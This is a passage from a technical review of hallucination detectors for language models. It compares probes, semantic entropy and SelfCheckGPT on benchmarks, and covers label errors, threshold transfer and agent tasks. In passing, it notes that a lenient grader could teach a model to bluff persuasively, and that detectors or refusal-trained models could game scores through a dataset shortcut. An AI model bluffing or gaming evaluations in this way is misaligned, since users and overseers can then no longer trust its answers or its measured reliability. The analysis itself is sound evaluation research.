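| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Falsehood probe | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

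The falsehood probe did best or tied for best in every column, but its AUROC ranged from 0.67 on summaries to 0.93 on tool use. Results also varied by model. On question answering, the entropy probe's AUROC was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.66 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Semantic entropy did far worse here than in the 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, where its AUROC averaged 0.79. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten, but that can't be the main reason. SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and had an AUROC of 0.92 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, so the samples contained useful evidence that the semantic entropy score didn't reflect. This may be partly because SelfCheckGPT scores the answer the user received, while semantic entropy scores the question. The quality of the clustering may matter too.

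Li and colleagues divided every dataset into training, validation and test questions, so the probes learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question they were tested on. This shows that a developer can build a good probe for many tasks, but it doesn't show that a probe built for one task works on another. Kossen and colleagues had earlier tested probes on new datasets, where falsehood probes lost more of their accuracy than entropy probes.

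There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, none of the AUROCs that Li and colleagues report by task type is below 0.50, although dozens are between 0.50 and 0.55. Detectors that work no better than chance should score on both sides of 0.50, so the benchmark may have reversed some scores after comparing them with the labels, which a user wouldn't have. Second, some test sets seem to be tiny. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, as one would expect if there were only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare.

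*HalluScan* reports such a reversal. It tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The paper attributes this to small models often repeating a common misconception when they are wrong and varying their wording more when they are right. Reversing the score gave an AUROC of 0.53 across all the answers. The best detector, which had the model rate each of its own claims from 1 to 10, reached 0.69.

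These pooled figures mix datasets with very different error rates. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of the Google queries and 2.5% of the school science questions. A detector that recognized only which dataset a question came from, and rated TruthfulQA riskiest and school science safest, would have an AUROC of 0.91. It would beat all six real detectors, even though it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one within any dataset. A probe, or a model trained to decline, could score well by learning the same shortcut.

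The differences in error rates also make thresholds hard to transfer. *HalluScan* chose thresholds on one dataset and tested them on the others using F1, which combines precision and recall. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA averaged an F1 of 0.82 on the Google queries but only 0.06 on the school science questions. Even on the Google queries, flagging every answer would give a higher F1, 0.85.

### Tasks with many steps

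The tool-use test in OpenHalDet involves choosing a tool and writing the call to it. Even an AUROC of 0.93 on this test doesn't show that a detector would work over a long task, in which an AI agent may search, run programs and edit files over dozens of steps.

False alarms accumulate over the steps of a task. If a detector flags 10% of correct steps and the flags are independent, it will interrupt 88% of flawless 20-step tasks. The model trained on refusals in the invented example declines 7% of the questions it would have got right, so it would also stop during 77% of these tasks at that rate. Both figures would be lower if the false alarms clustered in a few tasks, but a threshold that suits single questions is probably much too strict for an agent.

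Lin and colleagues give further reasons why methods for single answers don't carry over to agents. Each step depends on what the agent wrote before, so errors are linked. Some uncertainty also comes from tools and the outside world, and the model can't estimate it by examining itself. For example, if a search tool returns an outdated page, ten samples based on that page may all give the same wrong figure.

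A warning at the end may also come too late to prevent a harmful action. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration separately at early and late checkpoints during the task, which is how they found the late overconfidence mentioned earlier. They also argue that an agent's chance of failure is not enough to decide whether to step in. The decision also depends on whether stepping in now would change the outcome, since an interruption may help neither a doomed task nor a safe one.

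### When the labels are wrong

Every result in this field depends on a judgement of which answers are right. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively small OpenAI model, to label each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The model compared each answer with a list of acceptable answers and, where available, a list of known wrong ones. This is practical for 17 datasets, but the model can make mistakes and the lists can be incomplete.

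Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are actually wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Label errors therefore lower a good detector's measured AUROC toward chance, and the drop is larger when the model is more accurate. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the judge mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The measured AUROC is 0.85 on the example's original model (300 wrong answers, 700 right) and 0.79 on the trained model (100 wrong, 650 right). If a model got only 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, half of the answers labelled wrong would actually be right, and the measured AUROC would be 0.70. A detector can appear to get worse after training even if only the balance of right and wrong answers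 has changed.

The judge's mistakes also distort the count of delivered errors. The trained model with its detector delivers 60 wrong answers and 585 right ones, but this judge would mark about 86 of these 645 answers as wrong, compared with 320 for the original model. The measured drop in errors is therefore 73% instead of the true 80%.

Labeling mistakes can also make a method look better than it is if they correlate with its score. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade answers in four of the ten benchmarks they examined, and that such graders sometimes accept convincing wrong answers. A detector that rates confidently worded answers as more reliable would make some of the same mistakes as the grader, and those mistakes would count as correct. Training a model with a lenient grader could teach it to bluff more persuasively.

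Automatic grading may also have distorted the error rates in *HalluScan*. On a difficult science test, 97.5% of answers were graded correct, which is surprisingly high for models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the grading was probably too generous. The best detector's AUROC of 0.93 on that dataset is based on only five answers labelled wrong.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. OpenHalDet excludes them, which is reasonable for comparing detectors on one model but would hide the main effect of training a model to decline. Other studies, including the one by Yu and colleagues, count refusals as wrong. By that rule, the trained model in the example gets 350 of 1,000 questions wrong, compared with 300 for the original. The line between a refusal and a correct answer can also be unclear. One of the grading examples that Li and colleagues gave their judge lists "I have no comment"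 as an acceptable answer to a factual question, so the judge could label that refusal correct.

### Trained models on new questions, and the missing tests

Trained models also do less well on unfamiliar questions, though some gains carry over. CSR improved calibration about half as much on new datasets as on the one it was trained on. Jenane and colleagues' model, which learned to state its uncertainty on factual questions, was still well calibrated on school mathematics. Damani and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Their RLCR model had a higher AUROC on six other datasets than a detector fine-tuned on answers to the same questions.

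That result favours training, but the detector did better on mathematics when both were trained on it. The comparison left out semantic entropy, which needs graded answers only to set a threshold and so should lose less accuracy when the subject changes. These results also don't show how the trained models would do on the summaries, code and tool calls in OpenHalDet, where the detectors' scores varied widely.

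A fair test would run all four systems from the invented example on the same questions: the original model and the trained one, each with and without a detector. Researchers would refit the detector after training, since an outdated one could make training look harmful. They would limit each system to the same compute per question and report how many errors reach users at several levels of coverage. Prasad and colleagues' results on repairing false claims come close to this test for one model, because they allow a comparison of training and detection separately and together. But the systems weren't compared at equal coverage or compute, and the same AI model supplied both the training labels and the final grades.

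The test should also report self-consistent errors separately, because semantic entropy can't find them and a system could score well on average while missing nearly all of them. People would need to check a sample of the labels, especially for the most accurate systems, where label mistakes matter most. CSR and most of OpenHalDet used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so a university group could run the comparison on short questions without a frontier model. Long agent tasks would be harder to test, because a single run can take 50 steps and an early mistake may not show until the end.
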